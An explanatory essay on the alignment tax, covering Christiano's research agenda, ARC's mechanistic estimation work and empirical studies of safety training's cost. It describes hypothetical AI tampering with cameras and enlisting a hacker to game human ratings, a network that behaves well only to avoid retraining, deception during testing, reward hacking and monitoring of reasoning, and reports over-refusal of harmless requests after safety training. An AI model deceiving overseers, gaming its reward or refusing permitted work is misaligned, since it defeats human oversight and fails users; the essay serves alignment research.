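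| 5. Persuasion as fragility | An AI manipulates the people whose wishes an aligned AI follows. | Could be a huge liability, because people may refuse to cut themselves off from others |
| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to talk people into than others. | More important than fragility, because it matters before powerful AI exists |
| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy the world, and the majority can't make the same threat. | No strong view, but could be a big deal |
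| 8. Recklessness | Agents who don't mind the world's destruction take useful risks that others avoid. | Probably not a big deal, but "could easily be wrong" |
| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | AIs with clearly defined goals join forces more easily than humans do. | Probably not a big problem |
| 10. Simulations | Some civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, where the best strategies may be different. | Unlikely to matter much, and no obvious reason for the assumption to fail |
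| 11. Other preferences | People spend on the present, or have scruples about how they gain resources. | Mostly not a big deal, but not confident |

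## Why should alignment cost almost nothing?

The first failure on Christiano's list, that people can build powerful AI but can't make it work for them, can also be partial. People might make an AI work for them, but only by making it slower, more expensive or less capable. This handicap is the alignment tax. If the other ten failures don't occur, the tax is the only thing that keeps humans from matching an unaligned AI. They then keep their 99% if there is no tax, and nearly all of it if the tax is small enough.

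Christiano therefore made reducing the alignment tax a research goal. His Arbital essay *Scalable AI control* describes the goal as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values.

### Lowered goalposts

This goal compares humans with their rivals, so alignment research has less to achieve. An aligned AI only has to leave humans at least as well placed as their rivals to decide what happens, and it doesn't need to know what a good future would look like to do that.

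Even this comparison could be unfair to humans. Counting paperclips is easier than judging whether a society is just, so an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might always pursue it better than any AI could pursue ours. Christiano's answer was to compare the two on subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as getting money, working machines and protection from thieves. He asked whether an aligned AI can secure these things for its owner as well as an unaligned AI can secure them for itself. He thought that most catastrophes would come from AI failing to pursue such subgoals on humans' behalf.

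People would still have to use their influence well. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* treats how to do so as a separate social, political and philosophical problem, which includes avoiding a permanent dictatorship. Christiano's agenda covers only how to build very powerful AI that stays under its operators' control.

Aligned AI that is nearly competitive today could also fall behind as unaligned AI improves. Christiano gave the example of a car trained to copy a human driver. Human drivers take a few tenths of a second to react to brake lights, so even a perfect copy would wait that long before braking. A car trained to avoid crashes and arrive quickly could learn to brake at once. Better learning algorithms would keep improving the second car but not the copy, so the gap between them would grow. Christiano wanted scalable methods, which keep working as the underlying AI gets better.

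### The pressure to give up aligned AI

The argument so far assumes that the 99 groups of humans stick with aligned AI however high the alignment tax is. But a high tax gives them a reason to switch to unaligned AI. According to Christiano's (2017) *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, if researchers can't make efficient aligned versions of the AI systems that work, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. Unaligned AI then gains influence, and society faces a legal and political problem. How hard that problem is depends on how close the researchers came to succeeding.

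For example, suppose ten shipping companies use aligned AI to plan their routes. One company switches to an unaligned system that makes each delivery 10% cheaper, so it lowers its prices. The other nine can either switch too or lose customers.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market, because business customers can easily switch between companies' language models. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and had fewer users. The products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the safety measures were the reason. Leike also pointed out that even a company without rivals would want to avoid the tax, since customers pay less for a weaker product and every day of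 delay loses sales.

Switching can do more damage than slow growth because people who switch take their resources with them. If aligned and unaligned AI gather resources equally well, but 5% of the resources managed by aligned AI pass to unaligned AI each year, humans' share of resources would fall from 99% to half in about 13 years.

People who adopt unaligned AI might not be able to switch back. Christiano told Filan that people who dislike the effects of AI may have no comparably efficient alternative, which makes opting out a hard coordination problem. If unaligned systems did most of the world's work, including military work, they could also stop people from replacing them.

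The *alignment tax* entry describes two ways to deal with this pressure. People can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by agreeing that everyone will pay it, or researchers can reduce it. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano expected society to be willing to pay something, but thought a higher tax would make agreement harder. Enforcing rules is difficult within one country and harder between countries, because a country that holds back its AI industry risks being overtaken by a less careful one.

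Aligned AI could stay competitive despite a high alignment tax if governments could reliably impose that tax on everyone, so a low tax is not strictly necessary. Christiano's case for a low tax rests partly on the judgement that researchers should leave governments as little to do as possible.

### How low is low enough?

*Desiderata for AI alignment* lists competitiveness as one of three requirements, alongside security and scalability. Christiano observed that anyone can avoid building unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much they have to sacrifice. Ideally, aligned AI would be "just as efficient and capable as the best AI that we could build". It would need little extra data or computation and no extra engineering for each new use, and developers could still use any technique.

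Christiano would count a method as a success if the share of resources it needs falls towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on aligning a system that costs $100 million, and later $20 million on aligning one that costs $1 billion. Spending on alignment doubles, but its share of the system's cost falls from 10% to 2%. The essay on scalable control set a slightly looser standard, under which a method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy would also "seem great".

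Christiano also set such a strict standard to keep researchers honest. It is easy to see that a method that forbids some useful technique isn't fully competitive, but very hard to say how far behind it will leave its users. Researchers who accept "a moderate cost" can easily persuade themselves that their method meets that standard. This is a good reason to aim for a tax near zero, but it doesn't show that a method with a higher tax would fail in practice. Christiano also accepted that the requirements might be impossible to meet. In that case, researchers who understood exactly why could help society prepare.

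### One-off and recurring taxes

How much humans lose depends on whether the alignment tax is a one-time or recurring loss. Suppose they start with 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI starts with 1. If aligning their AI uses up 10% of humans' resources once, they have 89.1 units left, which is 98.9% of the new total. If both sides then grow equally fast, the human share stays at 98.9%. Even a one-time loss of half their resources would leave humans with 98.0% of the total.

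Now suppose that alignment doesn't reduce human resources at the start but slows their growth. The AI's resources double each year, while human resources grow 1.9-fold. Humans gain 90% a year instead of 100%, so this is also a 10% tax, but it applies every year. The AI catches up after about 90 years. If human resources grow only 1.5-fold each year, it catches up after about 16 years.

| Years | Human share after a one-off 10% loss | Human share with 1.9-fold growth | Human share with 1.5-fold growth |
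|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 98.3% | 84.8% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 23.9% |
| 50 | 98.9% | 88.4% | less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 37.0% | almost zero |

Within 14 years, the recurring 10% tax leaves humans worse off than a one-off loss of half their resources would, although it looks harmless for the first decade. Whether a tax recurs therefore matters more than its size at any one moment.

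Resources can't double forever, though, and a recurring tax does less harm if growth ends early. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use doubled every year, it would match the Sun's output in less than 50 years. At that point, humans whose resources grew 1.9-fold a year would still have nearly 90% of all resources, while humans whose resources grew 1.5-fold would have almost none. A tax of 1% a year, the level Christiano said would seem great, would take more than 900 years to reduce humans' share to half.

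A delay has the same effect as a one-off loss of resources. If the AI doubles its resources during a year that humans spend making their own AI safe, and human resources don't grow, the human share falls to 98.0%, the same as if humans had lost half their resources. If the AI kept doubling its resources each year while human resources stayed flat, it would catch up with humans after just over six and a half years.

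Leike's three taxes fit this picture fairly well. Development taxes, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate the AI's answers, are mostly one-off costs, though they can recur because developers have to align each new generation of AI. Time-to-deployment taxes are delays. Performance taxes recur, because a weaker system does less useful work for as long as people use it. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) contrasted solving the alignment problem once with spending a constant share of resources on safety forever. He proposed letting the tax vary with how capable the technology is, so that one description covers both.

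Leike thought that AI systems used for alignment research could have a far higher performance tax, because they don't have to compete for customers. Suppose untaxed AI could align a new system for 1% of that system's development cost. A 1,000% tax would make the alignment work eleven times as expensive, but still only 11% of the development cost. This works only if the new system's own performance tax isn't much higher than the last one's. Otherwise, the taxes compound from one generation to the next.

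### Training and performance

Hubinger's two tests, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness, help show which kind of tax a method imposes. A method can pass either test and fail the other.

In the microscope AI proposal, developers train a model only to make predictions, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge. The proposal probably passes the training test. Hubinger expected powerful predictors to be competitive to train, although extracting their knowledge might take considerable effort.

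Microscope AI's performance is more doubtful because the AI never acts. A drug company choosing three compounds to test next year could benefit a great deal from knowing what the model knows, but a company that answers a million customer messages a day could not, because it would have to hire people to write every reply. A rival with an AI agent would avoid paying those wages, so microscope AI would impose a recurring tax on this kind of work.

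Another proposal could do the reverse. Developers would train an agent by trial and error in a simulated world that rewards honesty, cooperation and obedience to human instructions. If the simulation also teaches the right skills, the agent might do any job as well as an unaligned one. But trial and error in a complicated world can be much more expensive than training on text, and the features that reward good behaviour could make the world even harder to simulate. A team with a six-month lead would lose it if this training took two extra years, however good the agent was.

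Hubinger added that if building powerful AI requires trial and error, the expense of that process matters much less, because developers of unaligned AI face the same expense.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated a system's cost from the date it is ready, and argued that performance, cost and date matter to different degrees in different futures. In one future, an AI that reaches a certain level can improve itself so fast that its owners soon control everything. A team that finishes 100 days after its rival will then lose, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually over several decades, the delay hardly matters, and the systems with the best combination of performance and cost will shape the future.

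In a third future, a few powerful factions spend years manoeuvring against each other, and the side with the cleverest AI advisers wins even if those advisers are expensive. Kokotajlo used this case to assess methods that train an AI to avoid large impacts on the world. Such an AI might compete well for ordinary work in a gradually changing economy, but it would be a poor adviser to a world leader, who needs advice that has a large impact.

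## Can any learning method be given an aligned version?

Developers who want the most capable AI will use whichever training method works best at the time. If alignment researchers have a safe version only of last year's method, those developers must either fall behind or give up on safety. Christiano's research therefore aims at a general recipe that would turn any learning method developers might use into an aligned one:

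- The input is a learning method A, which may produce unaligned systems.
- The output is a method A′, whose systems are aligned, perform about as well as the ones A would have produced, and cost little more to train and run.

Besides Christiano's spreadsheet, these conditions exclude an AI that sends every output to a panel of experts. Such an AI might be safe and perform well, but the experts would cost too much. Even if each method has an aligned version somewhere among all possible programs, developers still need a way to find it, just as Hex players need a way to find the winning move.

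The recipe has to cover black-box methods because they produce the best AI. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network does well on examples. Nobody designs these weights or knows how to interpret them. In *returning to arc*, a 2026 post, Christiano gave the example of testing OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 on random maths problems. Anyone can measure its success rate, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works. A recipe that required such an analysis would impose an enormous alignment tax, because its users would have to give up the most capable systems.

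### An unaligned benchmark

"Any learning method" is too broad a target to work on directly, so Christiano tries to safely match a few specific methods, each of which is an unaligned benchmark. One he described in 2018 has three parts that learn at the same time. Suppose developers use it to run a port, where it takes input from cameras and acts by moving cranes and sending messages.

1. A generative model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions.
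2. A reward function learns to predict people's ratings. People watch the predicted footage for the most promising plans and score it, and the function learns from their scores.
3. A policy learns to propose actions, and a value function learns to estimate how well things will go afterwards. They learn roughly as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. A tree search explores many possible continuations, using the generative model to predict each one and the reward function to score it. The policy then learns to propose the action that the search ranked highest.

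A better policy makes the next search better, which improves the policy further. Christiano thought a system trained this way could plausibly outcompete humans by a wide margin if its networks were very powerful.

The reward function is flawed because it favours plans whose footage looks good. People can follow simple plans, but when a plan is too complicated to follow, they can judge only the footage. The footage will look good if the port runs well, or if someone feeds false pictures to the cameras. Christiano expected false pictures to score higher, because what a screen can show is far less constrained than what a port can do. The system might arrange this with a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside hacker. Since the search selects for the highest score, it would tend to find tampering that people are least able to notice.

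An accurate generative model makes this more likely. It correctly predicts the false pictures, so the search can find out that tampering pays.

People could try to reward the system for leaving them in control, but they would have to distinguish real control from the appearance of it. Checking later whether they got what they wanted would be at least as hard, because they would have to judge the state of the whole world, perhaps far in the future.

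The policy and value function could go wrong even with a perfect reward function. Training tests them only on the situations that have come up so far, and many networks would do equally well in those. One network might aim to run the port well, while another might have a different goal and run the port well only because developers would otherwise retrain it. If thousands of ports used copies of the second network, the copies could all fail together once they no longer needed to look helpful.

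Christiano hoped to build an AI nearly as good as this benchmark by changing how people judge plans and how developers train the networks. Iterated amplification would give AI assistants to the people who score plans, to point out consequences they might miss. Other techniques would train the networks to avoid bad behaviour even in unfamiliar situations. But researchers had no complete procedure for aligning even this one method. They had no precise definition of "bad", although "incorrigible" was the leading candidate. They also didn't know whether the techniques could remove all bad behaviour, or whether amplification could be good enough without much extra overhead.

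### Looking for a story in which it fails

In *My research methodology*, Christiano explained how to look for a recipe. A researcher alternates between proposing an alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if it is unlikely to come true. A plausible story in which the algorithm is uncompetitive is also enough.

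When every algorithm seems to fail, Christiano checks the stories of how they fail for contradictions, and may add an assumption about the world that rules some of those stories out. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which in this research reduces the range of disasters an alignment method has to prevent.

Christiano described three rounds of this process. The port's tampered cameras are the story against the first algorithm, which relies on people's unaided ratings.

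The second algorithm is amplification. In the hypothetical case where it fails, training finds a good model of the world by searching through a vast number of possibilities, and nobody can divide this search into smaller questions for the assistants. The model can predict events the cameras don't show, such as which programs are running on the port's computers, but the assistants can't access those predictions. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind, and those who use it can't tell whether a plan involves hacking the cameras.

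Imitative generalization, the third algorithm, searches only for models that people can understand, perhaps with help, and use to predict the same footage. But suppose the best model describes the port entirely in terms of atoms. It can predict every pixel without representing cranes or thefts. People would need a dictionary that translates atoms into cranes and thefts, but a search that favours short, accurate models will leave the dictionary out because it makes the model longer without improving its predictions.

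Christiano noticed that this last story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer. But a model that uses simpler concepts would have the same problem if those concepts were still alien to people.

Working this way is fast because thinking of one failure is often easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. An algorithm for which nobody could think of a failure would also have a good chance of working on future AI whose design nobody can foresee. Many people told Christiano that no such algorithm exists. He put the chance of finding one at 25–50%, and thought a failed search would probably reveal some simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable.

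Failing to break an algorithm wouldn't prove that it is safe, since researchers may not have imagined what goes wrong. Christiano expected, at best, convincing arguments and years of failed attempts. Experiments would still have to measure the extra resources that the aligned version needs. A theoretical argument might show that this extra amount has a limit without showing whether the aligned version needs 1.01 times or 101 times the resources of the unaligned one, which is an alignment tax of 1% or 10,000%.

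### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all three stories, the AI has information that people need and can't get. In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made getting that information a research problem of its own, called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates it with a model that predicts security camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, even though it has inferred that the footage no longer shows the real room. The problem is how to get the model to report this.

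Developers could train it to answer questions like "Is the money still there?" in cases where people know the answer. But the model could learn either to report what it has worked out about the room or to report what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right, so these examples can't show which one the model has learned. The answers differ only when the footage fools people, which is when people most need the truth.

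*My Trip* describes the problem as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing models. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic still gave it as an example of a hard-to-supervise task.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, hoped to solve the problem by explaining why models behave as they do. If researchers knew that the bank model normally predicts quiet footage because nobody is in the room, they might be able to detect when it predicts the same footage for another reason, such as a tampered camera. But according to an ARC researcher's 2026 overview, nobody has managed to state this hope as a precise conjecture. ARC has largely set the idea aside while it works on finding the explanations.

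### Competing with sampling

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* proposes that a good explanation of a network should let a computer estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

The purpose is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose developers have a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and they want to train an AI until it almost never produces one. They need to know how often it does. If it does so once in a trillion inputs, a billion random tests will almost certainly find nothing.

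Understanding what causes catastrophic outputs can make their probability much easier to estimate. ARC imagines that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the probability that all three hold. Someone who knew the conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million samples, then multiply the results.

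ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network architecture has a "mechanistic" estimator for the network's average output. For any setting of the network's weights, there is an explanation, at most a fixed multiple of the weights in length, that the estimator can use to make its prediction. Given about as much time as *N* runs of the network would take, the estimator's mean squared error is no larger than the error from averaging *N* random samples.

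The error is an average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. If there were only one question, the explanation could contain the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the overview's rule of thumb is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Ordinary sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs as 1s and stay close to 0, unless the explanation gave a reason for the pattern. This seems perverse for an ordinary program, but a deceptive AI might behave well on every test because it is being tested.

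ARC expects that these explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans, and that an algorithm, rather than a person, would read them.

Developers would also have to find the explanations. In a second version of the principle, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which follows the training and takes at most a fixed multiple of its time. This is close to the recipe Christiano wanted, because it covers every learning method. ARC says that if explaining a network takes as long as training it, the alignment tax is 100%, "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That is far above the 1% Christiano had once said would seem great, although it applies to training and not to everything the finished system does. The conjecture also allows explaining to take many times as long as training.

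The explaining algorithm tracks training because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn anything from its code in a reasonable time, beyond which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights were like this, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record each new structure as training creates it. Even if this works, it may help only developers who train their own AI, not someone who receives a finished network from a stranger.

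### Results on random networks

ARC first found mechanistic estimators for some mathematical problems, such as estimating the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. Its main result on neural networks is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), including Christiano, took multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and estimated each network's average output over random inputs. Each unit in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it.

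A single unit shows how to do this without running the network. Suppose its total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative totals with 0. Calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Random sampling would take about 340,000 inputs to estimate that average with a typical error of 0.001.

The algorithm does similar calculations for a whole layer and uses the results to describe the inputs to the next. The totals in later layers don't follow bell curves exactly, and they depend on one another, so the algorithm tracks quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how much the totals vary and how they vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *n* units per layer, its mean squared error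 shrinks in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*. When *K* is 3, doubling the width of the network cuts the error to an eighth.

Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε², provided ε² is at most about 1/*n*². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of *n*. The proof covers units that apply polynomial functions and guarantees an advantage only for wide enough networks.

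They therefore also tested it on networks 256 units wide. With four hidden layers (those between the input and the output), their best algorithms beat sampling on computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was around a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

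The results on rare events matter most for safety. The algorithm estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. That many samples would have had only a 1% chance of including even one such event.

These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers haven't seriously tried to optimize their speed. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees apply to random networks and not to partly trained ones.

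The goal is to handle trained networks, which are much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need an explanation to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case and each step of training is the inductive step. ARC doesn't yet have the inductive step. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models that researchers still can't fully explain, although each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with trillions in the largest language models.

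Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and described its plan as two bets. The first is that every surprising pattern in a computation has an explanation, and the second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. Christiano considers the first very likely and gives the second less than even odds. Overall, Christiano put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. ARC is now a backup plan in case current methods stop working as AI becomes more capable, which Christiano considered 20–30% likely.

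### Could a universal recipe be impossible?

Some theorists have looked for limits that no alignment method could overcome. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of agreement. There are *M* objectives, such as honesty and privacy, and *N* agents, some human and some AI. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores differ by at most a small amount ε on every objective.

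Nayebi generously assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact, though they may begin with different beliefs. Even so, Nayebi's first proposition is that for some objectives, sets of states and initial beliefs, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε). Doubling the number of objectives (*M*) doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents (*N*) quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

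The formula gives a modest number of bits for any list of values that people could write down. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.01, it gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, if the constant of proportionality is 1. The number of bits becomes impractically large only when the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective.

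A stronger bound also grows with *D*, the number of possible states. It applies to agents who first settle on shared initial beliefs in a particular way, and whose beliefs change only gradually with each message. A task with 100 independent yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, so these agents could need an enormous amount of communication to agree. Nayebi also proved that perfectly rational agents always reach agreement eventually, after a number of messages that grows in proportion to *D* when the other quantities stay fixed.

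Agents with limited computing power, which learn about the world by sampling it, do even worse. If rare events matter, the resources these agents need can grow exponentially with *D*. In practice they will leave some rare states unchecked, so Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what people meant, is inevitable somewhere.

These worst-case results show that hard cases exist, but not that human values are among them. They also concern a harder task than the one Christiano set. An AI can try to do what its operator wants without agreeing with everyone about every value, just as a good assistant can work for someone whose politics they don't share.

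Nayebi also recommends a smaller target. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* proposes an AI with five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, preserve its off switch, tell the truth, avoid large impacts, and do its task. One reader objected that an AI that strictly maximised these in order would consider only the first, because two actions would almost never score exactly the same on it. Nayebi replied that the first four are simple checks on the next action, which an AI can satisfy completely before turning to its task. For example, it satisfies the first by waiting for approval.

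This approach avoids the problem of too many objectives, but it may make an AI less competitive. Waiting for approval takes time, and Nayebi says that safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with performance. Nayebi leaves the size of this disadvantage to experiments.

Nayebi also proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible AI, whether it will stay safe forever. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem by determining whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed no program can do. But developers don't need to judge every possible AI. Just as programmers routinely write programs that are certain to stop, a recipe could produce only systems that people can check. Nayebi showed that checking an AI's safety over a limited period is feasible.

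Another reader suggested that most of the information about human values might already be in language models' training text, so people would need to add only a short pointer to it. Nayebi answered that the lower bound applies wherever the AI gets the information. But the alignment tax includes only what an aligned system requires beyond what an unaligned one does, and developers of unaligned AI train on the same text.

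## How much capability does alignment cost today?

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing a model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before training minus its score afterwards. If a model answers 80% of maths questions correctly before and 76% after, the tax is 4 percentage points. This measure is narrower than the tax in Christiano's argument, because most of the training in these studies only teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

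The first measurements came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave models 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each task. This made small models worse at writing code but didn't make large ones worse at it. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to give answers that people preferred, and it did worse on some standard language tests. Mixing the original kind of training text back in greatly reduced the drop in scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews these results and a later one in which similar training made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. Since then, developers have begun training models to reason at length before they answer, and many newer studies examine whether safety training damages that reasoning.

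### Safety training can damage reasoning

*Safety Tax* (2025) found a large loss of capability. Huang, Hu and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions, using one of two datasets. The DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long written reasoning. The table shows the model's average accuracy on two maths tests and a graduate-level science test, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

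| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model performing worse than it had before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered performance by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the prompts harmfully. Either kind of training took less than 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

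A model can lose ability without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, its science score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third model, DeepSeek32B, the score fell by only 1 point. They suggested that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled DeepSeek32B's own reasoning.

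*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method rewrites the safety examples to resemble what the model would write. This improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, compared with ordinary training on the original examples. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the examples were less like their own writing. Much of the tax Huang and colleagues measured may therefore come from crude training data, which developers can improve.

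### A method with almost no measured loss

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the alignment tax by changing how the model is trained. Each step of training adjusts a model's weights in the direction that most improves its score. When the direction that improves safety partly opposes the direction that improves reasoning, the method removes the opposing part. For example, if safety lies to the north-west and better reasoning to the east, the safety adjustment goes due north. The method also trains the model on maths, coding and general knowledge throughout.

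Sun and colleagues tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model. In the table, ability is the average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge. Safety is the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defences.

| Parameters | Ability before | Ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 56.0 | 98.0 |
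| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 53.2 | 98.4 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 56.0 | 100.0 |

Two of the three models improved slightly, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, and the largest model solved one more of them after training. Without that one answer, its average would have fallen. Some losses also don't show in the averages, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test.

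The comparison also favours the method, because the models practised maths and coding while they learned to be safe. To isolate how safety training affects ability, Sun and colleagues would have to compare them with models that had the same practice but no safety training. Without the practice, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a maths test, and 30.1% instead of 33.7% on coding. The results show that developers can make a model much safer and keep its overall ability about the same, but some of the practice may have made up for ability lost in safety training.

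The five tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, such as a programmer asking how to kill a frozen process. This is a common complaint about safe models, and a model that refuses more of these requests can become less useful even if its maths scores hold up. Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion model on harmless questions that look dangerous. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless questions to the training reduced refusals to 22.3%, but the model's average on two safety tests fell from 99.0% to 96.0%. The test questions are unusually easy to mistake for dangerous ones, so everyday users would see fewer refusals.

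### Changing what a model reads first

Refusing to help a poisoner is only a small part of what Christiano means by alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour closer to that meaning, such as deceiving people, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of these models, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high.

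The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and one trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. Both models then received the same further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After that, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose misaligned actions 34% of the time and the second 9%.

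The model with the extra documents averaged 45% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Scores on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while scores for following instructions stayed at 62%. Adding the documents only near the end of training reduced the average loss to about 2 percentage points. One version of this used a billion extra tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 0.2% more training text.

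This is a small loss of capability for a large change in behaviour. But Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so they can't tell how much of the 2-to-4-point loss is due to chance. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, which these models were too weak to attempt.

### Keeping watch on a model's reasoning

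Many developers also read a reasoning model's written thoughts for signs that it is planning to misbehave. This works only if the thoughts reveal what the model is going to do, a property researchers call monitorability. If the most capable models reasoned in ways that people couldn't follow, keeping their reasoning readable could also mean giving up some capability.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between monitorability and capability. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the two rose together on maths but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks. Training that model only to follow instructions made its reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance. Developers therefore can't assume that more capable models will be easier to monitor, or that making a model monitorable will always reduce its performance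 by the same amount.

Reading a model's thoughts also takes computation. OpenAI's monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. If a company with a fixed number of chips monitored everything, it would get about 17% less work out of them for as long as the monitoring continued. But the system also looks for data theft and other security problems, which a company might want to detect even if it cared nothing about alignment.

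### Searching for fixes that preserve ability

Some alignment fixes reduce a model's capabilities and others don't, so the size of the alignment tax depends partly on how thoroughly people search for fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this search to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, with five agents working in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour and checked the score.

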